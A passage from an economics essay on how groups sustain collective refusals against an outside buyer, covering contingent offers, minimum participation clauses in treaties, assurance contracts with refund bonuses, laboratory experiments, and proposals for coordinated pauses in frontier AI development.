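A group may be able to give its members a veto. In Dal Bó's model, a committee hears the outsider's offers and then votes in secret on whether to switch to unanimity. This option prevents the outsider from influencing the committee at no cost. The outsider can block the switch by fully compensating one member if it needs unanimous support, but has to compensate every member if any one of them can demand it. Suppliers cannot vote to change how many of them the agents need, but if they pooled their data in a joint venture, its rules could require every member's consent to a licence. A single member could then block a deal that suited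 everyone else.

Members may also dislike leaving. Dal Bó considers members who suffer for voting yes even when their votes change nothing, perhaps because of a bad conscience or angry constituents. Influencing their votes is then no longer free. Suppose each supplier who leaves feels shame equivalent to losing 5. Ana will not leave for 0.10 even if she expects Ben to go, because she would end up at −4.90 by leaving and −2 by staying. The agents have to promise 9.10 for a decisive exit and 3.10 for any other, and splitting the group costs them 6.20. That is about thirty times the old price, but still only a tenth of what they save.

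### How people respond to the offers

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, ran the monopolist's game as an experiment, with one participant as the seller and two as its customers. In some sessions the seller had to make both customers the same offer, and in others it could make them different offers. Landeo and Spier also varied whether the customers, before answering, could send each other non-binding messages about what they intended to do.

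*Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo, 2012) summarizes findings that excluding the rival was surprisingly easy. Customers who could not communicate failed to hold out together even when the seller had to treat them alike. When they could communicate, exclusion under equal offers became less likely and sellers offered more. But when the seller could also discriminate among them, exclusion became more likely again, and sellers turned to divide-and-conquer offers.

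Boone and colleagues point out that, without communication, discrimination did not raise the exclusion rate. A seller has little need to divide customers who are already failing to coordinate. This suggests that communication helps a refusal coalition a good deal against an outsider that makes everyone the same offer, and less against one that targets individuals with separate offers.

Landeo and Spier also had a computer generate the offers in some sessions. Customers accepted exclusive contracts more often when a human seller had chosen the terms than when the computer had. Landeo suggests that people may feel some obligation to reciprocate a human seller's fairness. It is hard to say how people would respond to an AI agent that stood to gain from their answer.

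The experiment by Boone and colleagues gives a better idea of what it costs to split a group. In it, 198 students in Copenhagen played the game with the payoffs given earlier. Each played 20 times, with changing partners and no communication.

| How the seller made its offers | How often it kept the rival out | Average total payment when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | 53% | 286 |
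| Different offers at once | 59% | 254 |
| One at a time, second customer sees first offer | 81% | 248 |
| One at a time, second customer does not see first offer | 74% | 261 |

The difference between the two versions with simultaneous offers was not statistically significant, but approaching the customers one at a time raised the rate. Boone and colleagues suggest that customers who answer at the same time can still hold out together. Few sellers prevented this by offering one customer more than 335, and those who did earned less on average than those who made two moderate offers.

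The theory predicted that the first customer approached would accept 1 point or nothing. Sellers offered her more than 180 on average, and customers in that position almost never accepted 35 or less. Some people refused even when it cost them money. After the first customer had said no, second customers turned down offers of more than 335 at least a quarter of the time.

An offer of 0.10 would therefore probably fail with real suppliers. But sellers in the experiment still paid only around 250 to impose losses of 670. Agents with 60 to save could afford to offer several members 5 or 10 each. We can also learn little from the experiments about how people would respond to Dal Bó's promises, because each payment depended only on the customer's own answer.

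In an experiment by Smith that Landeo describes, exclusion was less common when the seller needed a larger share of customers to sign, while the number of customers made no significant difference. A refusal that can survive several members leaving should therefore be safer than one that depends on every member, at least against flat offers. Members could also agree to report every offer and answer all of them on the same day, which would make it harder to win them over one at a time.

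### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Some of these problems arose in February 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI industry. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was negotiating with Anthropic's rivals, including Google and OpenAI. "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter from employees of those two companies, urged their leaders to insist on the same limits. It argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that another would give in, and that this could work only while nobody knew where the others stood.

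At the end of the month, the government moved to cut Anthropic out of federal work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said it had kept to the same limits. According to the company, the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were largely for show. Other critics noted that the contract allowed the military to use the models for all lawful purposes, which Anthropic had refused to accept. In March, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the original deal. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that a supplier should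 not decide how the military could lawfully use its tools.

This was at most a loose refusal coalition. The employees who signed the letter did not control their companies' contracts, and the letter did not bind the companies to refuse together. If the Pentagon needed only one capable supplier, any company that agreed to its terms could end the others' leverage. Publishing where people stand can reassure a company that fears refusing alone, but a company that knows its rivals will refuse may also realise that its own agreement is now worth more.

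As the argument over whether OpenAI broke with the other companies shows, companies that object only to certain terms can disagree about whether a new contract contains them, especially if outsiders cannot read all of it. The ten suppliers do not have this difficulty because each one either sells or refuses. Any penalty for leaving would have required OpenAI and the other companies to agree beforehand on what counted as leaving.

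## Minimum participation clauses

A minimum participation clause prevents an agreement from binding anyone until a stated number or share of parties has joined. A company that is afraid to refuse alone needs more than a statement of its rivals' intentions. It could sign an agreement that takes effect only if they sign too. Almost all environmental treaties have such a clause, according to *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011).

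Suppose the ten suppliers write a pact whose signatories must refuse to sell, but only once eight have signed. A supplier who signs while the others hold back can go on selling, so she ends up with 0 instead of the −2 she would have got by refusing alone. The suppliers could also set the threshold at ten. If nobody refuses outside the pact, the payoffs are:

| Other suppliers who sign | Threshold of eight: sign | Threshold of eight: stay out | Threshold of ten: sign | Threshold of ten: stay out |
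|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Either threshold removes the fear of refusing alone. A threshold of ten also removes free-riding, because a supplier who stays out prevents the refusal she hoped to profit from. Signing is then never worse than staying out, and it is better if the other nine have signed.

With a threshold of eight, the group still has to settle which two stay outside, but failing to settle it matters much less than before. When ten suppliers without a pact chose independently, none of them refused. Under the pact, each weighs a gain of 4, if hers is the eighth signature, against a loss of 2 if eight or nine others have signed. She is indifferent when

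4 × P(exactly 7 others sign) = 2 × P(8 or 9 others sign).

This happens when each supplier has about an 84 per cent chance of signing. At least eight then sign about 78 per cent of the time, so the clause alone raises the chance of success from zero to about 78 per cent.

Under either threshold, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to sign, because a lone signature achieves nothing. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, suggest that such outcomes are unstable because a lone signatory also loses nothing by signing.

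### How countries choose a threshold

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, use a three-stage model to explain why countries that would like to free-ride agree to a clause against it. Countries first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies, such as how much pollution to cut. In equilibrium only some countries sign, and the threshold holds the signatories together. Even countries that do not intend to sign often agree to the threshold.

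In Barrett's ten-country example, only three countries stay in the treaty without a clause, and an outsider gets 6,200. With a threshold of eight, each member gets 13,600. If a member stayed out, there would be no treaty and it would get only 3,800. The two outsiders get 26,200 each, so they have even more reason than the members to want the clause. A threshold of ten is better still for the group, because every country gets 20,000. Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011), in *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, report that in models with identical, fully informed countries, all of them usually end up in the treaty.

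These models rest on the assumption that the treaty fails if one signature is missing. But if nine of Barrett's countries had signed, each would get 16,600 by lowering the threshold to nine and going ahead, but only 3,800 by giving up. The tenth country might expect this and stay out to get 32,600.

Using a model in which countries differ in size and influence, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, found that requiring everyone to join would be efficient but that negotiators may settle on a lower threshold. A country with enough bargaining power can secure a threshold that leaves it free to stay outside. Weaker countries cannot expect to do this, which may be why small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour high minimums in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), a survey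 of delegates to climate talks. Wangler and colleagues also describe a model by Harstad in which countries vote by majority and there may be no threshold that beats all the others.

Uncertainty is another reason not to require every supplier to sign. Suppose each of the ten is 95 per cent likely to sign, independently of the others, since any of them might be ill, short of money or stubborn. All ten will sign only 60 per cent of the time, but at least eight will sign 99 per cent of the time. *Flexible Integration*, the article that sets out Harstad's model, treats rigid cooperation as an extreme remedy for free-riding and finds that rules on mandatory and minimum participation are generally better.

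### Groups that chose their own threshold

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund tested whether people would choose a sensible threshold and then meet it. Their 72 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, the group first voted on how many members an agreement would need. Players had 60 seconds in which they could see one another's intended votes and change their own, and the number with the most votes became the threshold. They then had another 60 seconds to join or decline, again seeing one another's choices, so a player always knew whether her decision was decisive.

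Each player in a group of six earned 10 points if no agreement formed. Each member of an agreement contributed 10 points, which brought every player in the group about 4.5. In half of the groups, all six contributions brought this return, so everyone earned 27 if all six joined. In the other half, contributions beyond the third brought nothing. In those groups, members of a three-player agreement earned 13.5 and outsiders earned 23.5, and everyone earned 13.5 if all six joined.

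Players who cared only about their own points should have voted for six in the first case and three in the second, and the agreement should then have formed.

| | All six contributions useful | Only three useful |
|---|---|---|
| Group chose a threshold of three | 5% of rounds | 49% of rounds |
| Group chose a threshold of six | 72% of rounds | 26% of rounds |
| An agreement formed | 85% of rounds | 47.5% of rounds |
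| Agreement formed after a group chose three | 67% | 47.5% |
| Agreement formed after a group chose six | 95% | 71% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The clause worked well when every member was needed. In three comparable experiments without such a clause, groups had earned between 22 and 60.5 per cent of the maximum. But when only three members were needed, about a quarter of the votes went to a threshold of six, which wasted half the contributions. Groups that chose a threshold of three failed to form an agreement more than half the time.

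Those failures were mostly deliberate. McEvoy and colleagues counted 31 of them, and in 18 the player who blocked the agreement had voted for a threshold of three but wanted three other players to meet it.

Their explanation is that some people dislike earning less than others. In the model they use, a member's satisfaction falls by *α* times her average shortfall against the other players, where *α* measures how much she minds the shortfall. In an agreement of three, three of the five other players each earn 10 points more than she does, so her average shortfall is 6. Joining gains her 3.5 points, so she will block the agreement if *α* is above about 0.58. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016) later tested this more directly in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*. When they held the threshold fixed and widened the gap between members and outsiders, agreements formed less often.

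The ten suppliers should have less trouble. When eight of them join the refusal, each member is behind only two of the nine other suppliers, by 2 each, so her average shortfall is 0.44. She gains 4 from the refusal, so she would block it only if *α* were above 9. Resentment is a bigger danger when a few members bear the whole cost of a refusal and most people stay out of it.

### Requiring everyone or allowing exceptions

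Gerber and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule directly. They put 196 students in groups of four for ten rounds and gave each student 20 points a round. Each point put into a common fund returned 0.4 points to every member of the group. If all four joined an agreement to contribute everything, each earned 32 points. If three joined and the fourth kept all her points, the three earned 24 each and the fourth earned 44.

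Agreements formed in 57 per cent of rounds when the rule required all four participants and in 44 per cent when it required only three, a difference that was not statistically significant. The easier rule therefore did not produce more agreements. It did lead to lower average contributions, 9.3 points compared with 13.6, and that difference was statistically significant.

Under the rule that required three members, all four students joined in only 9 per cent of rounds. Students were also less willing to join after a round in which three had contributed while the fourth was free to keep her points.

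Another version of the experiment addressed the worry that a group will lower its threshold after failing to meet it. Groups first tried to get all four members to join and, if that failed, tried again with a minimum of three. They reached agreement in 53 per cent of rounds and contributed 12.4 points on average, which was not significantly less than under the strict rule. Knowing they had a fallback evidently did not ruin the first attempt. However, Gerber and colleagues found that students were less willing to join in the second attempt than when the minimum had been three from the start.

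A threshold below full membership also gives people a reason to decline early. The first to decline can free-ride, and the agreement then depends on those who have not yet decided. In *Not It*, McEvoy tested for this effect in groups of ten whose members could join or decline at any moment. When an agreement needed three members, most of the first decisions were to join, and the threshold was met in 96 per cent of rounds. When it needed six, most of the first decisions were to decline, and the threshold was met in 62 per cent. Contributing also cost more in the groups that needed six, so the higher threshold was not the only difference. With a threshold of eight, two of the ten suppliers could free-ride, which would give each a reason to decline first, whereas a threshold of ten would leave no room for free-riding.

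### Eleven states, 55 states and a list of 44

Treaties have set different thresholds for taking effect. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the ozone-depleting substances consumed in 1986. The Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases, needed 55 countries and 55 per cent of 1990 emissions.

Both clauses combine a number of countries with a share of the problem, which makes sense when countries are unequal. Eleven small countries could have signed the Montreal Protocol without much effect on the ozone layer. A refusal coalition whose members withhold different amounts would want to do the same. Suppliers with archives of very different sizes should set a threshold for the share of data they hold together. Otherwise, the agents could do without the small archives and buy from the largest.

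A share threshold gives the largest members power over the rest, because their participation can decide whether it is met. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the others could not reach the 55 per cent threshold without Russia. In 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that this would speed up ratification. Russia ratified later that year, and the protocol came into force in 2005. A decisive member can seek a reward from its own side for joining, as well as from an outside buyer for staying out.

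The Montreal Protocol's participation threshold was low enough that most countries could stay out, but its ban on trade with non-members gave them a reason to join.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot come into force until it is ratified by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. More than 170 countries have ratified it, but it is still not in force. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The clause protects each country from giving up tests while a rival keeps the right to them, but it also gives every country on the list a veto. An outsider that wanted to block the treaty would need only one of the 44 not to ratify, which is much less conspicuous than breaking a promise.

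A clause that requires every party to join can work in a smaller group. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund cite the convention on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, which needed all 13 of its parties to join and did come into force.

### Starting and continuing

All these clauses concern how an agreement starts, and they do not necessarily affect what happens if a member leaves later. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty among several countries does not end merely because membership falls below the number it needed to come into force, unless the treaty says otherwise.

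An entry threshold gives a country a reason to join a treaty but not to stay in it. In Barrett's ten-country example, if the threshold is ten, a country that never joins gets 3,800, because there is no treaty. If it joins, waits for the treaty to come into force and then withdraws, it gets 32,600 as long as the other nine carry on.

The agreement needs a continuing condition that makes it lapse if membership falls below a stated number, so that members have a reason to stay. We can learn little from the experiments about how well this would work, because players who had joined an agreement could not back out before contributing.

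A continuing condition would mainly protect the suppliers who stay in the pact. Suppose eight have signed a pact with an entry threshold of eight, and one leaves. Without a continuing condition, the other seven still have to refuse, although the agents no longer need them, and each ends up with −2. With one, the pact lapses at once, so they can go back to selling and end up with 0. The condition also reduces the pressure a contingent offer puts on suppliers. A supplier who expects a colleague to leave no longer fears a loss of 2, so the agents cannot charge her for permission to sell, though they can still win her over with 0.10.

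### Withdrawal and notice

Most treaties let members leave, but the terms vary widely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares several treaties to find what terms would suit one that capped the computing power used to train an AI. The New START nuclear treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention set three months' notice. The Paris Agreement on climate sets a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set two years. Weapons treaties often require a departing member to cite "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests.

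A treaty without an exit clause is harder to leave. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, members can withdraw only if they originally meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. But governments may refuse to join a treaty they cannot leave, and Finke warns that members with too little freedom are more likely to break the rules.

For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that members could leave early, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when an outsider began building would be free of the cap by about the time the outsider could start training. Finke would leave the exit clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching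 up.

A notice period also gives the other members time to persuade a departing member to stay. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many members still do not accept it as valid. A duty to give reasons therefore seems more likely to start an argument than to stop a determined country from leaving.

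A notice period could be more useful against an outside buyer than between governments, because it delays what the buyer is paying for. Suppose going without suppliers costs the agents 20 a month. If a supplier can leave today, they pay her 4.10 and save the 60 that the concession would cost. If she has to keep refusing for another three months, they pay her 4.10 and also lose 60 while they wait, so granting the concession would cost them less. Two months' notice would not be enough, because waiting would cost only 40.

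Longer notice is better for a refusal, whereas Finke wants it short enough for members to respond to a rival. A notice period has two weaknesses. The agents could pay suppliers to give notice long before they needed the goods, or build up a stock in advance. A supplier who has taken their money could also start selling before her notice expired, unless a court or some other authority could stop her.

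### Ten members or eight

Suppose the suppliers' pact needs ten members both to start and to continue. Nobody can free-ride, but the agents can offer one supplier 4.10 to leave, and if she does, the pact lapses for everyone. The clause makes the refusal more fragile than necessary, because nine suppliers could have kept refusing and still won.

The nine might notice this and sign a new pact without her, since each would get 4 from continuing and 0 from giving up. The agents would then have wasted their 4.10. But if suppliers expect the rest to regroup, each of them can leave without being paid and collect 6 as a free-rider, so anything that helps the group survive a departure also makes leaving more attractive.

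The other option is a pact that requires only eight members but has ten. It stays in force if two leave, which is useful if someone falls ill or loses her nerve. But this also lets two suppliers leave to free-ride, after which the agents can end the refusal for 4.10 as before.

Members beyond the required minimum make the refusal harder to break only if something besides the clause keeps them in. Even then, recruiting still more people would not help, because agents who need three suppliers never have to win over more than three.

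A penalty for leaving could keep the spare members in, and it could be much smaller than in a group without them. Leaving never gains a supplier more than 2 before any payment or penalty, so with a penalty of 22 the agents would have to pay each leaver at least 20, whatever form their offers took. Paying three leavers would cost them the whole 60 they hoped to save. If a single exit could end the pact, the penalty would have to be around 60.

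## Assurance contracts and refund bonuses

A minimum participation clause makes it safe to sign a pact, but a supplier who expects the others not to sign still has no reason to do so. Economists have looked for ways to solve this problem, mostly while studying how to fund public goods without taxes. Their starting point is the assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people make it and otherwise leaves the pledger no worse off. On crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter, for example, people promise money towards an organiser's target and keep it if the promises fall short.

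### Why nobody may sign

Bagnoli and Lipman analysed assurance contracts in 1989, allowing contributions of any size. Tabarrok's *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) uses a simpler case, in which a town needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. If everyone helps build it, each person gains 900. Someone who stays at home while the others build it gains 950, and someone who works on a dike that never reaches six feet loses 100.

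The mayor first announces that work will begin only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. That removes the risk of losing 100, but people are still tempted to stay at home. He then requires the whole town to agree, which removes the temptation too, just as a threshold of ten does for the suppliers.

But if two or more people say no, none of them can get the dike built by switching alone, so none has a reason to switch. In a town of 25, more than 33 million combinations of yes and no are equilibria, and the town builds the dike in only one of them. A pact that needs all ten suppliers has 1,014 equilibria, and the collective refusal goes ahead in only one.

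Gerber and colleagues thought such failures would be unstable because a lone signatory loses nothing. Tabarrok points out that agreeing usually takes some effort, even if only a walk to the town hall, so a person who expects failure is better off staying at home. Suppose a supplier gains 4 from the refusal but loses 0.5 by signing, through the time it takes and the risk of annoying the agents. She signs only if she sees at least a 12.5 per cent chance that all nine others will. If they decide independently, each must be about 79 per cent likely to sign.

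### A bonus for signing a pledge that fails

Tabarrok's solution is to pay those who signed the pledge if too few people sign. This payment is called a refund bonus, and an assurance contract that includes one is called a dominant assurance contract.

In his model, an organiser offers the same contract to *N* people. If fewer than *K* accept, she pays a bonus of *F* to each person who accepted. If *K* or more accept, each of them pays her *S*, and she provides a public good worth *V* to each of the *N* people. When *K* equals *N*, a person who declines gets nothing, because the project cannot go ahead without him. If he accepts, he gets either *F* or *V* − *S*. As long as both are positive, accepting is his dominant strategy.

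Suppose an organiser offers the suppliers a pledge to refuse, with a threshold of ten and a bonus of 1:

| Other suppliers who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 |

A supplier no longer has to guess what the others will do. If she expects too few of them to sign, she should sign to collect the bonus. Since all ten reason this way, all ten sign, and the organiser pays nothing. Tabarrok compares this to a government's promise to repay bank deposits, which can prevent the panic that would make the government pay.

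The bonus can be very small, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing. But signers have to believe the organiser would pay it, and Tabarrok simply assumes they could enforce the contract.

If the threshold is below ten, suppliers can free-ride again and signing is no longer dominant. With a threshold of eight and suppliers who decide independently, a bonus of 1 raises the chance of success only from about 78 per cent to about 82 per cent. The bonus adds little because the clause has already removed most of the fear of signing, and the main remaining reason not to sign is the wish to be one of the two who stay out.

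The problem disappears if the agents grant better terms only to suppliers who signed. Tabarrok shows that when an organiser can exclude people who decline, accepting is the dominant strategy at any threshold. A refusal coalition therefore has a reason to demand a licence for its members instead of a higher price for everyone.

The model also assumes that the organiser knows what the project is worth to people. Tabarrok considers a large group in which each person's value is private and equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum. An organiser who wants the highest profit then asks for about half of them to sign, and succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts* makes the related criticism that these contracts cannot raise much money if it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. The organiser of a refusal would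 have to judge how much each supplier could afford to lose, and suppliers might have good reasons not to tell her.

### Two minutes to raise 300

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested refund bonuses on students in groups of ten. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars, and each student had a private value for it, drawn at random between 20 and 100. The group had two minutes to pledge. Students could see the running total and add to their pledges, but could not withdraw them. If the total reached 300, every student, including those who had pledged nothing, received their value for the project. Otherwise, the students got their money back.

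Some projects offered no bonus, while others added 20 per cent to the refund, either on all pledges or only on those made in the first minute.

| | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on first-minute pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that reached 300 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus cost per project, including successes | – | 21.43 | 12.79 |
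| Organiser's average return if the project really costs 273 | 15.41 | 3.09 | 16.39 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate significantly, with no significant difference between them. Limiting the bonus to early pledges cut its cost by about 40 per cent. An organiser who kept any money raised above the true cost of the project would have earned slightly more with the early bonus than with none, even after paying the bonuses on failed projects.

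When the bonus covered all pledges, students tended to wait. Most projects reached the point where one student could profitably cover the remaining amount alone, but typically only ten seconds before the deadline, which left little time to settle who would do it. With the early bonus, projects typically reached that point about a minute before the deadline.

Limiting the bonus to fewer people worked less well than limiting it to a shorter time. Of the projects that offered a flat bonus of 6 to anyone who pledged at least 30, 63 per cent succeeded, compared with 48 per cent when only the first five to pledge that much could claim it. A smaller early bonus of 10 per cent also did less well, with 49 per cent of projects succeeding.

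These results suggest that someone organising a refusal should pay people to sign early, when signing is riskiest. They are weaker evidence on whether a refusal would survive opposition, because every project in the experiment was worth much more to the group than it cost, and nobody stood to gain from its failure apart from the modest bonuses.

Offering a bonus can also signal that the organiser expects to succeed. In *Signaling Quality*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) gave participants acting as entrepreneurs either a good or a bad project and let them decide whether to offer a bonus. Participants offered one more than twice as often for good projects, which were less likely to fail, so they were less likely to have to pay it. Investors backed projects with bonuses at more than three times the rate of those without. An organiser who risks her own money might similarly encourage workers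 who are unsure whether a strike can succeed.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023) lists four attempts. Only one clearly succeeded, raising $300 from 20 people for an election-reform group. An offer to write a book review failed after attracting nine of the ten $25 pledges it needed. Commenters called a third contract, for a series of dinners, a scam, which is an understandable suspicion when a stranger offers to pay people if his plan fails.

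### When a buyer offers the bonus

In August 2026 Tabarrok announced a general guide to the research in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*. He presents refund bonuses there as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 conclusion that no decentralised pricing system could provide public goods at the right level.

The newest experiment he covers, also with Cason and Zubrickas, suggests that refund bonuses can help break a collective refusal. A buyer needs to assemble property from several owners, each of whom may hold out for more. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a bonus paid to owners who agreed to sell if too few others agreed. With the bonus, owners made 35 per cent more sales by the second half of the sessions, and the buyer reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

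AI agents could use the same contract to break a refusal. Suppose all ten suppliers are refusing, only those who refuse will get the concession, and the agents need three sellers. The agents offer a contract to buy at 4.10 that takes effect once three suppliers have signed. If fewer sign, each signer gets a bonus of 0.10. A supplier who signs first gives up nothing, because she goes on refusing until two others sign. If two have already signed, she gets 4.10 by signing and 4 by holding out, so signing is better in either case. The agents pay 12.30 in total, more than the contingent offers described earlier would cost, but no supplier has to abandon the refusal alone.

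### Signing and then refusing

A crowdfunding pledge ends when the organiser collects the money, so a contributor who later changes her mind has nothing left to withhold. A supplier who signs a pledge to refuse has not yet given up anything, and she has to turn the agents down every day until they give in.

The refund bonus gives suppliers a reason to join but not to stay, because the organiser no longer owes it once the tenth supplier has signed. A treaty's entry threshold has the same limitation. Tabarrok's proof covers only the decision to sign.

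An organiser could extend the bonus by promising to pay members who are still refusing if the refusal later collapses. Suppose eight suppliers are refusing and she promises 3 to each member left stranded. A stranded member then ends up with 1 instead of −2, so staying is better than leaving whatever the other seven do. The promise removes the fear that others will leave first, but the agents can still promise two members 4.10 each for a decisive exit and 1.10 each for any other exit. Both leave and neither exit is decisive, so the agents pay 2.20 in total, while the organiser owes 18 to the remaining six.

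### Paying suppliers not to sign

The agents can also act before the refusal starts. In the earlier pledge, with a threshold of ten and a bonus of 1, if the agents offer one supplier 4.10 not to sign, she does better by accepting, since the refusal is worth only 4 to her. The other nine sign, the pledge fails, and the organiser owes them 9 in bonuses.

Two contingent offers are cheaper. The agents promise Ana and Ben 4.10 each for declining if the other eight and the other of the pair all sign, and 1.10 each if the pledge would have failed anyway. Assuming that the other eight suppliers sign, the payoffs, with Ana's first, are:

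| | Ben signs | Ben declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana signs** | 4, 4 | 1, 4.10 |
| **Ana declines** | 4.10, 1 | 1.10, 1.10 |

Both decline, so the agents pay 2.20 and the organiser owes 8 to the suppliers who signed. The bonus raises the price of each contingent offer from 0.10 to 1.10, because the agents have to outbid it.

A larger bonus would not raise the price much further. With a bonus of 3, two contingent offers would cost 6.20, so the agents would go back to paying one supplier 4.10. Too large a bonus would also give the suppliers a reason to make the pledge fail. At 4.50, nine signers would collect 40.50 from a failed pledge, while a successful refusal is worth 40 to all ten suppliers together, so the suppliers could do better by paying one of their number not to sign.

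Lowering the threshold helps a little. If the pledge needs only eight signatures and the agents will grant the concession only to signers, all ten suppliers want to sign. The agents then need three suppliers to decline to keep the pledge below its threshold, so they make contingent offers to four, as they could with a refusal already under way, which costs them 4.40.

Few people want a crowdfunded project to fail, so its organiser can expect to pay no refund bonuses. Someone organising a refusal faces an opponent that wants it to fail and can make her pay bonuses at little cost to itself. After a few failed pledges, she might be unable to afford bonuses for another.

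### A walkout by AI researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, is close to an assurance contract. Researchers at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI, would pledge to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every lab signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal suggests seven labs, including two in China, and leaves *N* and *K* open.

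Signers would have to prove where they worked. The organisers would keep signers' names secret until the pledge reached its threshold, but would publish a running count for each lab without naming the labs. A signer whose circumstances changed could withdraw.

Here the labs are like the outside buyer, since the researchers would be withholding labour from them. Requiring *N* signatures at every lab reassures researchers that they won't give a rival lab the lead, but it also lets any one lab block the walkout by keeping its own signatures below *N*. Secrecy makes this harder, because the lab doesn't know whom to pay. It could still promise to pay all of its researchers if the walkout never happened, but that would cost much more than paying a few.

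Signing is also far riskier than walking to the town hall. The proposal acknowledges that researchers could lose their jobs over a walkout, that some on work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. By Tabarrok's reasoning, a researcher who doubts that enough colleagues will sign has a strong reason not to sign.

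A refund bonus might change her mind, but the proposal does not include one, and the right to withdraw would let people exploit a bonus. Someone with no intention of walking out could sign, hope to collect the bonus, and withdraw if the count came close to *N*. To prevent this, the organisers would have to stop withdrawals before the deadline or pay only people who could no longer back out.

Nothing in the proposal would keep researchers away for the full *K* months, either. If a lab offered a large bonus to those who came back after a week, only their conscience and their colleagues' opinion would stop them from accepting. Those may matter a good deal to people who have risked their careers on principle, and the organisers would publish their names once the pledge took effect.

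A reader objected that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that people generally think labs still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact.

### Conditional statements by the labs

Leaders of AI companies have also said they might stop if others did. In January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so" (quoted in New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

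In June, Anthropic argued in an essay, *When AI Builds Itself*, that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. In its view, a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, with a way to check that they had. The company would slow down or pause only if its peers verifiably did so too, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Calls for Coordinated Industry Pause on Frontier AI Development* (2026).

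Each lab in a joint pause could gain by carrying on while the others stopped, even though a pause is not a refusal to deal with a buyer. Nobody would need to bribe a lab to leave the pause, because customers and investors would reward it for pulling ahead.

| | Who has to join | What starts the stoppage | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' walkout | *N* employees at every frontier lab | Enough signatures | Conscience and reputation |
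| Hassabis's answer | All the other big AI companies | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's statement | Several leading labs in several countries | Agreement, with proof that others have stopped | Checks that nobody has yet worked out |

None of the three includes a refund bonus, and only the walkout has a text that people could sign. Signatures matter because if every lab promises only to stop once the others have stopped, they can all be left waiting for someone to go first. An assurance contract avoids this by requiring all the labs to stop at the same moment, when the last one signs. Anthropic evidently has something like this in mind, but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that its proposal was short on specifics.

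A signature would not be enough, because a lab might sign and go on training its next model in secret, whereas the ten suppliers can see who is selling. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that Anthropic compared a pause to nuclear arms control but acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A refund bonus would not help with this, since a lab that intended to cheat would sign readily.

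### "Pacing the Frontier"

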